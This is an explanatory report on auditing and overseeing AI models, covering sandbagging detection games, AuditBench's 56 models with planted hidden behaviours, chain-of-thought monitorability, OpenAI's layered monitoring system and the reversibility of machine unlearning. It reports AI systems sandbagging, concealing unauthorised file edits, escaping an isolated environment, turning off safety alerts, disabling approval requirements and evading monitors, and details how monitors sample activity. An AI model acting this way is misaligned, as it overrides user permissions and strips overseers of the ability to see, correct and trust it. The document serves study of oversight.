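In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and accused all three honest ones of sandbagging. A probe correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, and was more useful than reading transcripts. But the harmless oddities also triggered probes, and the team could not tell which readings to trust.

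In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some of the honest ones. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a game with one blue team and so few models cannot establish a detection rate. The red team also built its models to defeat detection, which is closer to what a dishonest developer might do than to a fault that arises by accident. The game is still a good reason not to let an auditor fail a product on a probe reading alone. It also suggests that developers can briefly train a model on examples of a test before measuring its dangerous abilities, which does not require detecting anything.

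### AuditBench and its 56 models

In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each to show one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Some copies learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to reveal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

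The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them matched. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each audited model and set-up.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate across the 56 models |
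|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool for behavioural audits | 30.9% |
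| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best set-ups do not involve reading activations, but they need more than a customer's chat window because the auditor must be able to change the format in which the model receives text. This is a smaller request than asking for the weights, and a law on auditors' access could include it.

The interpretability tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and two methods for turning activations into words. They helped most with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker secrecy training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, agents using the tools did three to four percentage points worse on average than agents that could only chat. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Agents found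 the behaviour in these models only 22.2% of the time across all set-ups, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

Despite these averages, interpretability tools did help in some cases. One model, trained on documents, expressed scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific AI legislation. Agents that could only chat identified this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, they saw features related to AI governance and regulation, questioned the model about them and succeeded in eight. But two of the set-ups that used varied prompts succeeded in 15. No interpretability tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When agents had that model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

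A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering for honesty, by contrast, often made models admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and agents wasted time on these false admissions. Better auditors might use the same tools better, so the poor results are partly due to Haiku 4.5's limits as an auditor.

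AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. A regulator also could not accept ten guesses, most of them wrong, as a finding. The planted behaviours may be easier to detect than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this by comparing a model's weights before and after such training. A fault that develops gradually over months of ordinary training may not cause such a change.

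### When defensible choices change the explanation

The games test whether auditors can find a fault. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would explain a model's ordinary behaviour the same way. He studied circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. He used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections, and a standard task in the field, in which the model should continue "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna".

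To find a circuit, analysts disable or replace connections in the model and measure how much worse its answer gets. They have to choose how to disable a connection, how to alter the prompt for comparison, how to score the change in the answer and how much of the model to keep. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options that appear in published software, and ran every valid combination. He publicly committed to an analysis plan before the main run. One option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

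He then used fixed code to turn each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's general logic. Each statement recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few or many components.

Mahale's first measure is the flip rate, F, the chance that two combinations picked at random lead to different statements:

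F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of combinations, and each n is the number that led to a given statement. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six place the behaviour in the early layers and four in the late layers. Then F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 53%.

His other measure is the share of combinations that lead to the most common statement, which is 60% in this example. He proposes letting a company file an explanation only if this share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20%, the share must reach 80%, so the company could not file the ten analysts' explanation.

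In his experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with a share of 41.1%, placed the behaviour in many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, placed it in a few components, mainly in the late layers. A company could have filed either statement and cited published methods to support it.

No single choice explained all the flips. When Mahale made every analyst use the same scoring method, the most influential of the seven choices, the flip rate was still 59.4%. When he compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which part of the model they lay in, the rate fell to 27.1%. Random sets of connections had a higher rate on that last comparison, 38.2%, so the method does find something real.

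The 73.2% should not be quoted as a failure rate for interpretability. It comes from one task on one small, old model, and nobody knows whether a larger model would give a higher or lower figure. Mahale planned to repeat the test on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when he published. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and one scoring method accounts for 52% of those that did, although it made up only a quarter of the combinations in the original design. He also counted every combination equally, whereas real analysts would probably favour a few popular settings and so agree more often. The figure does not apply to probes or to the attribution graphs that Anthropic draws for Claude.

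If a standards body prescribed every setting, two analysts would file the same explanation, but it could still be wrong. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain that if incompatible explanations fit the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is true. Analysts need a different kind of evidence, and for an AI model they can often get it by intervening on the model, as Anthropic's researchers did in the Dallas test.

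Behavioural audits also have trouble producing consistent results. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another and AI judges score the result from 1 to 10. They varied the material given to the auditing model. In one pairing of models, giving it a real software project as inspiration cut the score for cheating on programming tasks from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, giving it records of the target model's earlier behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and a summary of the earlier test was enough to produce most of that increase. The three judges agreed moderately, scoring 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

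It would therefore be unfair to reject interpretability for a weakness that behavioural audits share. But if two behavioural auditors disagree about how often a model cheats, a regulator can still read the transcript in which it cheated, whereas a regulator given two contradictory circuits has nothing comparable to check.

### What interpretability has added before release

Anthropic has used interpretability in assessing several models before release. Interpretability has been most useful so far for detecting evaluation awareness, which behavioural tests cannot easily measure because a model may notice that it is being tested without writing so. According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, as quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Someone reading only the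 model's written reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

Anthropic can also suppress the activations that represent being tested and see what changes. According to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, doing this made Claude Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look safer than it would be in use. Anthropic also suggested that the model recognises misuse partly by suspecting a test, which would help it recognise misuse outside tests as well. Mowshowitz replied that this should not be hard to check. Under either explanation, behavioural testing alone would not have revealed the issue.

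In other cases, interpretability has mostly corroborated what testers had seen. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and covered it up, for example by editing files without permission and keeping the changes out of the record. Ken Huang's newsletter *Agentic AI* reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. This makes an innocent mistake less likely but does not rule it out. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly for a user. This could help developers decide what training to try next, since explaining a rule to a model that already represents it may achieve little.

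*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, reports that the sparse autoencoder covered only one layer of a model snapshot, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Outsiders cannot repeat the analyses because Anthropic does not publish the weights. The evaluators may also share blind spots with the model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that they come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

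### Foundation, supporting evidence or neither

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want interpretability to be the technical basis for audits, certification and insurance. The best argument for this is that an honest model and a deceptive one, like the two bookkeeping agents, can pass the same tests and differ only in their internal workings. Orgad and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability.

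Audits may need interpretability tools, but that does not make the tools reliable. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that current methods do not scale to leading models, and warn of "explanation theater", in which persuasive accounts fail under scrutiny. They propose designing models for inspection from the start, with separable parts and permanent logs, which would make the models somewhat less capable. This proposal gives a regulator little help with models already on the market.

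Others treat interpretability as one line of evidence among several, roughly as Anthropic does. The argument for this is that different methods can make different mistakes. The autoencoder pointed agents towards AI regulation when ordinary chat had not, and the agents then confirmed the lead by asking questions. A false lead wastes some of an auditor's time, while a true one can expose a fault that would otherwise reach users. AuditBench complicates this argument, because a bad tool can distract an auditor from a search that would have succeeded. Auditors would do well to finish a round of ordinary testing before they look at the internal evidence.

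Mahale argues that circuit evidence, as researchers now produce it, is not fit to file, though he does not call interpretability worthless. His strongest point is that a company that can choose among thousands of defensible analyses can file whichever explanation suits it, and nobody could call the filing false. His criterion would expose this, and a regulator could apply it without deciding which analysis is correct. However, the company itself lists the defensible choices and could leave out the inconvenient ones. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "Validity Case", which ties each claim to its evidence and permitted uses, and submit it to independent reviewers. Their proposal is meant for AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants, but the same reviewers could check a company's list of choices.

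The last two positions are compatible, and the evidence supports both. An auditor can use a feature or a probe reading to choose the next test, then file the result, and a second auditor can repeat the test. A company that wants to file the internal explanation itself should have to show how often other reasonable analyses agree with it.

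## How much oversight do readable reasoning and human supervisors provide?

Auditors examine a model before it goes on sale, but an AI agent may later work for hours and take thousands of actions that no auditor foresaw. Developers oversee this work mainly by using other AI systems to read the agent's chain of thought, watch its actions, and alert a person when something looks wrong. This catches a good deal of misbehaviour. But the chain of thought may leave out what drove an answer, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its chain of thought than earlier models did. People also see only the small share of cases that the monitoring systems flag.

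### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model writes a fragment of a word at a time and can do only so much calculation before each one. On a hard problem, it does better if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, like someone doing long division on paper. Reinforcement learning strengthens this habit because writing down useful steps leads to right answers, which earn rewards. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that training does not penalize a model for what it writes in its reasoning, which gives it little incentive to disguise that reasoning.

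Supervisors need a model's written reasoning because they cannot check everything an agent produces. OpenAI noted in March 2025 that nobody can realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. But it found that its models often wrote down plans to cheat explicitly, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that another language model could flag these plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says the developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it, but warns that such monitoring is "not a panacea".

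An agent's reasoning is most useful when its actions are ambiguous. For example, if an agent does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose.

### When the working leaves out the reason

Suppose a pupil copies the answer to an exam question from the teacher's desk and writes plausible working above it. The working may be correct, but it is not why she chose the answer. Researchers call a model's chain of thought faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

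In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, reveals what influenced their answers. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had very probably used the hint, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. These models are now old, and the test is a hard one for chain-of-thought monitoring, because a model can use a hint without writing out any steps. A model that needs several written steps to plan a fraud has less opportunity to leave them out.

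Faithful reasoning helps only if the monitor can judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had an open-weight DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. They then altered the activations associated with identifying a flaw, which changed 15 of 59 verdicts. Random alterations changed between 5 and 11, so the result is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the answer.

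Li and colleagues then asked three OpenAI models to judge the analyses. The judges had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, but their majority verdict matched the human label only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed moderately, scoring 0.56 where 1 is perfect agreement, while the AI judges scored about 0.15 against either person. Across the three models tested, the judges marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. The sample is small and covers one specialised task, but the result suggests that an AI monitor can be misled by a confident technical explanation.

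A monitor can also succeed without getting any information from the reasoning. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues inserted hints from a supposed authority, and a monitor correctly identified the answers that had changed, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. If a company reports that its chain-of-thought monitor caught every case, a regulator should ask how many it would have caught without the chain of thought.

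### How OpenAI measures what a monitor can learn

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour. Its researchers built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 settings. Some make a controlled change, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

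Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduce the suite along with a new measure, which combines misses and false alarms:

g-mean² = (share of true cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0 because it clears no honest work.

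In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's reasoning worked much better than monitoring its actions and outputs alone in almost every setting. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. One test of flattery was an exception, where monitorability was very low. The company also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". A regulator could in principle require a hospital or a grid operator to accept it.

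Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, helped too. The reasoning the model wrote before replying was more useful to the monitor than the reply. OpenAI has since published part of the suite so that other developers can run it, although some tests depend on private data.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. That September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of previous models.

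Most of the fall came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or nothing, and left out evidence that a monitor would need. When OpenAI compared passages of similar length, much of the gap with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared. A gap remained in two settings, one of which tested whether a patient's opinion sways answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as Claude's had in Anthropic's test.

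Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found signs that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that a difficult task forces a model to write out its reasoning.

OpenAI also tested how well models could control the style of their reasoning, for example by asking them to solve exam questions while reasoning only in lowercase letters. When the chains of thought were about a thousand word fragments long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model with as much control as Astra might also be able to write reasoning that reassures a monitor. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. But OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the risk may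 mostly concern misbehaviour that requires little reasoning.

OpenAI has not explained the change, but it is quite confident that Astra's architecture did not cause the increase in control. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so let a model do more of its work between written words. Several outside safety experts told Fortune they worried that rivals might take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

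OpenAI released Astra partly because it found the model better behaved than Sol. In one comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use, and an AI monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, against 73 of Sol's. The monitor could flag a model less often for the same conduct if that model leaves less evidence. This worry is smaller for serious acts such as deleting data without permission, because the acts themselves are visible and because OpenAI found Astra's actions easier to monitor than Sol's.

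### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Rewarding models for reasoning that looks honest can backfire. OpenAI found in 2025 that strong training pressure on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. The company therefore tries to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the AI graders that score its work during reinforcement learning. In September 2026 it included this practice in guidelines for frontier training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

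At least once, graders accidentally saw the reasoning of several OpenAI models during some of their training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning is a sensible precaution, but Astra's case suggests that it is not enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of reasoning affected Astra, yet Astra's reasoning still became less informative. Less direct pressures can have the same effect, such as a limit on reasoning time, which rewards a model for writing less.

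### AI systems that watch other AI systems

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The first stage uses little computing power, and later stages use more. Probes scan the agent's activations and pass anything suspicious to an AI reviewer, which reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer is concerned, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can alert a person.

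Since probes detect only what someone trained them to find, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the probes missed one kind of misconduct entirely and it happened 20 times, at least one case would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of reaching the reviewer. A single act would have only a 5% chance, so sampling is good for discovering patterns of misconduct but poor at stopping one disastrous action. Activity from OpenAI's largest training runs and its staff's coding agents skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

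The system has had one clear success. During a training run in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. In the replay, the security team received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI ran the test itself on an attack that had prompted it to expand the monitoring. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its misalignment monitors were not running during the July evaluations in which the attack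 began, so better detection would not have helped there.

AI agents can interfere with the systems that monitor them. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened and turned off some internal monitoring alerts (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026). The same month, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

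### What is left for people to do

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent partly as a system that people check far less often than it acts. It names automation bias and approval fatigue as two weaknesses of asking a person to approve the agent's actions. Approval fatigue occurs when people who face constant requests stop examining them. The paper does not measure either weakness. False alarms probably make both worse, since a reviewer who has dismissed ten alerts in a row may not look hard at the eleventh.

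If a reviewer needed two minutes per task, reading all 54,218 of OpenAI's replayed tasks would take about 226 eight-hour days. The monitor attached minor flags to 13.62% of Astra's tasks, and reading those alone would take 31 days. Reading the 34 tasks with serious flags would take a little over an hour. A person can review those 34 carefully, but only by trusting the monitor about the other 54,184.

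Oversight also depends on how quickly people can respond. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects concerning activity. For the most urgent alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, which may be acceptable for a coding task but far too long for an agent that can move money.

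Asking permission first avoids the delay if someone is there to answer. In simulated tests by the AI Security Institute, Astra often asked the user before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra set up a recurring agent and turned off the requirement to approve each of the agent's actions.

Human oversight at this scale means that people decide in advance what an agent can access, investigate the alarms that AI systems raise, and stop the work when necessary. For example, in long-running sessions, OpenAI's monitor can pause the model, and the user then decides whether to continue. This oversight is useful, but it is much less than a reader might expect from the words "human oversight", including where the EU AI Act requires it.

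A regulator can find out how much supervision there is by asking how many alerts each reviewer handles in a shift, how long it takes to stop an agent, and whether the agent can change its own permissions. The company could also plant known misbehaviour among ordinary cases and record how many of the planted cases the monitors flag for review and how many of those the reviewers catch.

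## Can a model be made to forget personal data or dangerous knowledge?

Developers cannot yet make a trained model reliably forget personal data or dangerous knowledge. They can train a new model without certain data, or make an existing model much less likely to use what it learned. Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or skills. This should leave the model with less to misuse, whereas monitors and human reviewers try to stop it from misusing what it knows. Unlearning is useful while a company keeps the model's weights private, but much less useful once anyone can download and retrain the model.

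### Two reasons to want a model to forget

Some demands for unlearning are legal and concern who had the right to use particular data. For example, a patient may ask a company to erase posts she wrote on a medical forum, a novelist may object to a chatbot that recites his chapters, or a regulator may find that a company collected photographs unlawfully.

Other demands come from fear that a model could help someone do harm, such as making a pathogen, breaking into a computer network or producing abusive images. In these cases, it hardly matters which documents the model learned from or whether the company had permission to use them.

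A method can succeed at removing someone's data from a model but fail to keep the model from sharing dangerous knowledge, or vice versa. If a virologist asks a company to remove a paper from its training data and the company retrains its model without it, the company has honoured the request, but the model may still explain the same virus from other papers. If the company instead trains the model to refuse questions about viruses, the model may be safer, but it was still trained on the paper.

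### Four ways to make a model forget

The most thorough method is to delete the unwanted data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this exact unlearning because the deleted data cannot have affected the new weights. Retraining wastes what the developer spent on the old model. A developer can reduce the cost by planning ahead, for example by splitting the training data into ten parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. One deletion request then requires retraining only one of the ten models, but 20 requests scattered at random would, on average, affect nearly nine of them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers cannot apply such schemes afterwards to a model they trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3.

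Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model resembles one that never saw the data. In the strictest versions, researchers prove, usually with a stated probability, that the two models are similar by some mathematical definition. Nearly all these proofs concern older kinds of model, such as image classifiers. Most of what developers call unlearning in language models has no such proof. They train the model to avoid certain outputs, then ask it questions to see whether the training worked. Bogen and colleagues think this is more like alignment training than forgetting.

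Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to alter one fact or behaviour. In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This technique is better suited to correcting a wrong date of birth than to removing a subject as broad as virology. The old fact may also still be extractable. In 2023, Patil, Hase and Bansal tried to extract facts that editing had supposedly deleted from the model GPT-J, and succeeded 38% of the time.

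Output filtering blocks answers that contain unwanted material but does not change the model itself. Filters are cheap and easy to update, but they protect only the service that runs them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

### Removing data, removing knowledge and suppressing an output

Bogen and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, argue that people in policy debates confuse removing data with suppressing outputs. A third aim, removing knowledge, is the hardest of the three to define.

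A developer can find and delete individual items of data before training, but knowledge is spread over many items, and a model can put it together from harmless ones. For example, a model that has learned high school chemistry could work out the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing everything that contributes to this ability would mean removing high school chemistry, so a person, not an algorithm, has to decide where to stop.

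Removing data therefore does not guarantee that a model will stop producing something similar. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs in which he appears. Similarly, a model that has never seen a woman's medical records might correctly guess her condition from her age, her address and what it learned about similar people.

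Suppressing an output does not remove the information from the model's weights either. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a lawsuit may still reveal the details in response to an unusual request. Users can also supply the missing information themselves. If someone pastes a withdrawn paper into the conversation, the model can reason about it as if no unlearning had taken place.

### How representation misdirection works

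The best-known attempt to remove dangerous knowledge comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), continues a model's training with two aims. It scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text and leaves its activations on other text unchanged. Training minimises this loss:

loss = F + αR

F = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the word fragments t in dangerous text

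R = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the word fragments t in harmless text

M(t) is the list of activations the model produces at one chosen layer when it reads the word fragment t, and M₀(t) is the corresponding list from the model before unlearning. The researchers pick a random direction u at the start and keep it fixed, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists of numbers. F is the forget loss, R is the retain loss, and α sets the weight of the retain loss.

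Suppose a layer has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 6.5, the value Li and colleagues used for their smallest model. The target c·u is then (3.9, 5.2). If a dangerous word produces the activations (1, 2), it adds 2.9² + 3.2², or 18.65, to the forget loss. Training reduces this loss by moving the activations towards (3.9, 5.2). Every word in the dangerous text has the same target, so the later layers receive much the same meaningless pattern whatever the text is about.

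The retain loss limits the damage elsewhere. If a harmless word also produced (1, 2) in the original model and now produces (1.1, 2), the squared distance is 0.01. Multiplied by α, which is 1,200 for this model, that small drift adds 12 to the loss, nearly two-thirds as much as the dangerous word adds. Li and colleagues used research papers and computer code as dangerous text and Wikipedia articles as harmless text. They changed only three layers of the model.

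RMU disrupts the model's processing of text that resembles the dangerous examples, so its effect depends on which text the model treats as similar. The formula contains no term for any particular fact, and RMU never locates the knowledge it is supposed to remove.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues also built the test that most later studies use. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, written by specialists. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about knowledge related to it and removed sensitive items. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They applied RMU to biology and computer security but not to chemistry, because they doubted that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

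The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU in three open-weight models. Unlearning should lower the scores in the first two rows and leave the others unchanged.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological security (dangerous) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Computer security (dangerous) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
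| General knowledge, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Ordinary computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, Yi's biological security scores imply that unlearning cut the share of answers it knew from about two-thirds to about 8%. Li and colleagues held back 122 questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr scored similarly on these and on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

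The average for general knowledge fell by only one or two points, but it covers dozens of subjects, and scores in two of them fell sharply. Yi's virology score fell to the level of guessing, and its ordinary computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. A medical student or a network engineer would find this model much less useful. In a separate trial, the researchers used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr. Its scores on law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, as intended, but its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

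Li and colleagues suggest that a company could get around this problem by offering the public the unlearned model and giving the full one to vetted users, such as virologists and security staff. This works only if the company controls access and can reliably check who its users are.

Low scores on dangerous questions are also weaker evidence of forgetting than they look. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) calls low accuracy on this test alone "insufficient evidence of selective forgetting". A model that had lost all its abilities would also score about 25%, by guessing. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) cut Zephyr's computer security score from 43.1% to 26.5%, with less than a point lost on general knowledge. It redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights could skip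 this step and get the original model back. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a test score whether the knowledge has gone.

### How much comes back

Li and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of the unlearned models, and these did only slightly better than guessing at picking out the right answers. This at first seemed to show that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge. An automated attack that quickly got the original Yi model to answer two dangerous questions also produced only gibberish from the unlearned one, even after seven hours, though two questions are too few to establish much.

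Li and colleagues then tested whether further training could undo the unlearning. They applied RMU to another small model, Mistral-7B, and retrained it on the same computer security text they had used for unlearning. Its performance on the dangerous questions recovered. They say that RMU does not reduce the risk from models whose weights are public. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before a model is deployed.

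That test does not show whether the knowledge survived, because retraining on the original text could also have taught it again. Other evidence more clearly suggests that it did survive. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which an unlearned model regained dangerous abilities after training on unrelated, harmless material, which could not have taught them. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a simple change to the activations recovered a significant proportion of the knowledge, but not all of it. The proposed explanation is that RMU works mostly by flooding the model with noise, and that a weaker, deeper effect remains when the noise is removed. If so, the probes failed to find knowledge that was still there.

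*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why the effect is so easy to undo. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and little in others. RMU makes much of its change in the directions of greatest variation, where later training can easily reverse it. The paper proposes a version of RMU that changes activations only in the directions where they vary little. The idea is plausible, but the defence needs testing by people trying to break it.

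Other researchers have built methods specifically to resist retraining. According to Casper and Mindermann, the best of these withstand only several hundred steps, where each step adjusts the weights once using a batch of text. For comparison, Li and colleagues tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 steps when tuning RMU. Undoing a good defence can therefore take about as much training as installing a simple one. A hostile government, a competent criminal group and many hobbyists could afford that much training.

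The short gap between open and closed models makes this more urgent. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability measured. If a closed model has dangerous knowledge that needs unlearning today, an open model may need a stronger safeguard within a year.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter dangerous text out of the data before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, more than ten times as many as existing defences added after training withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

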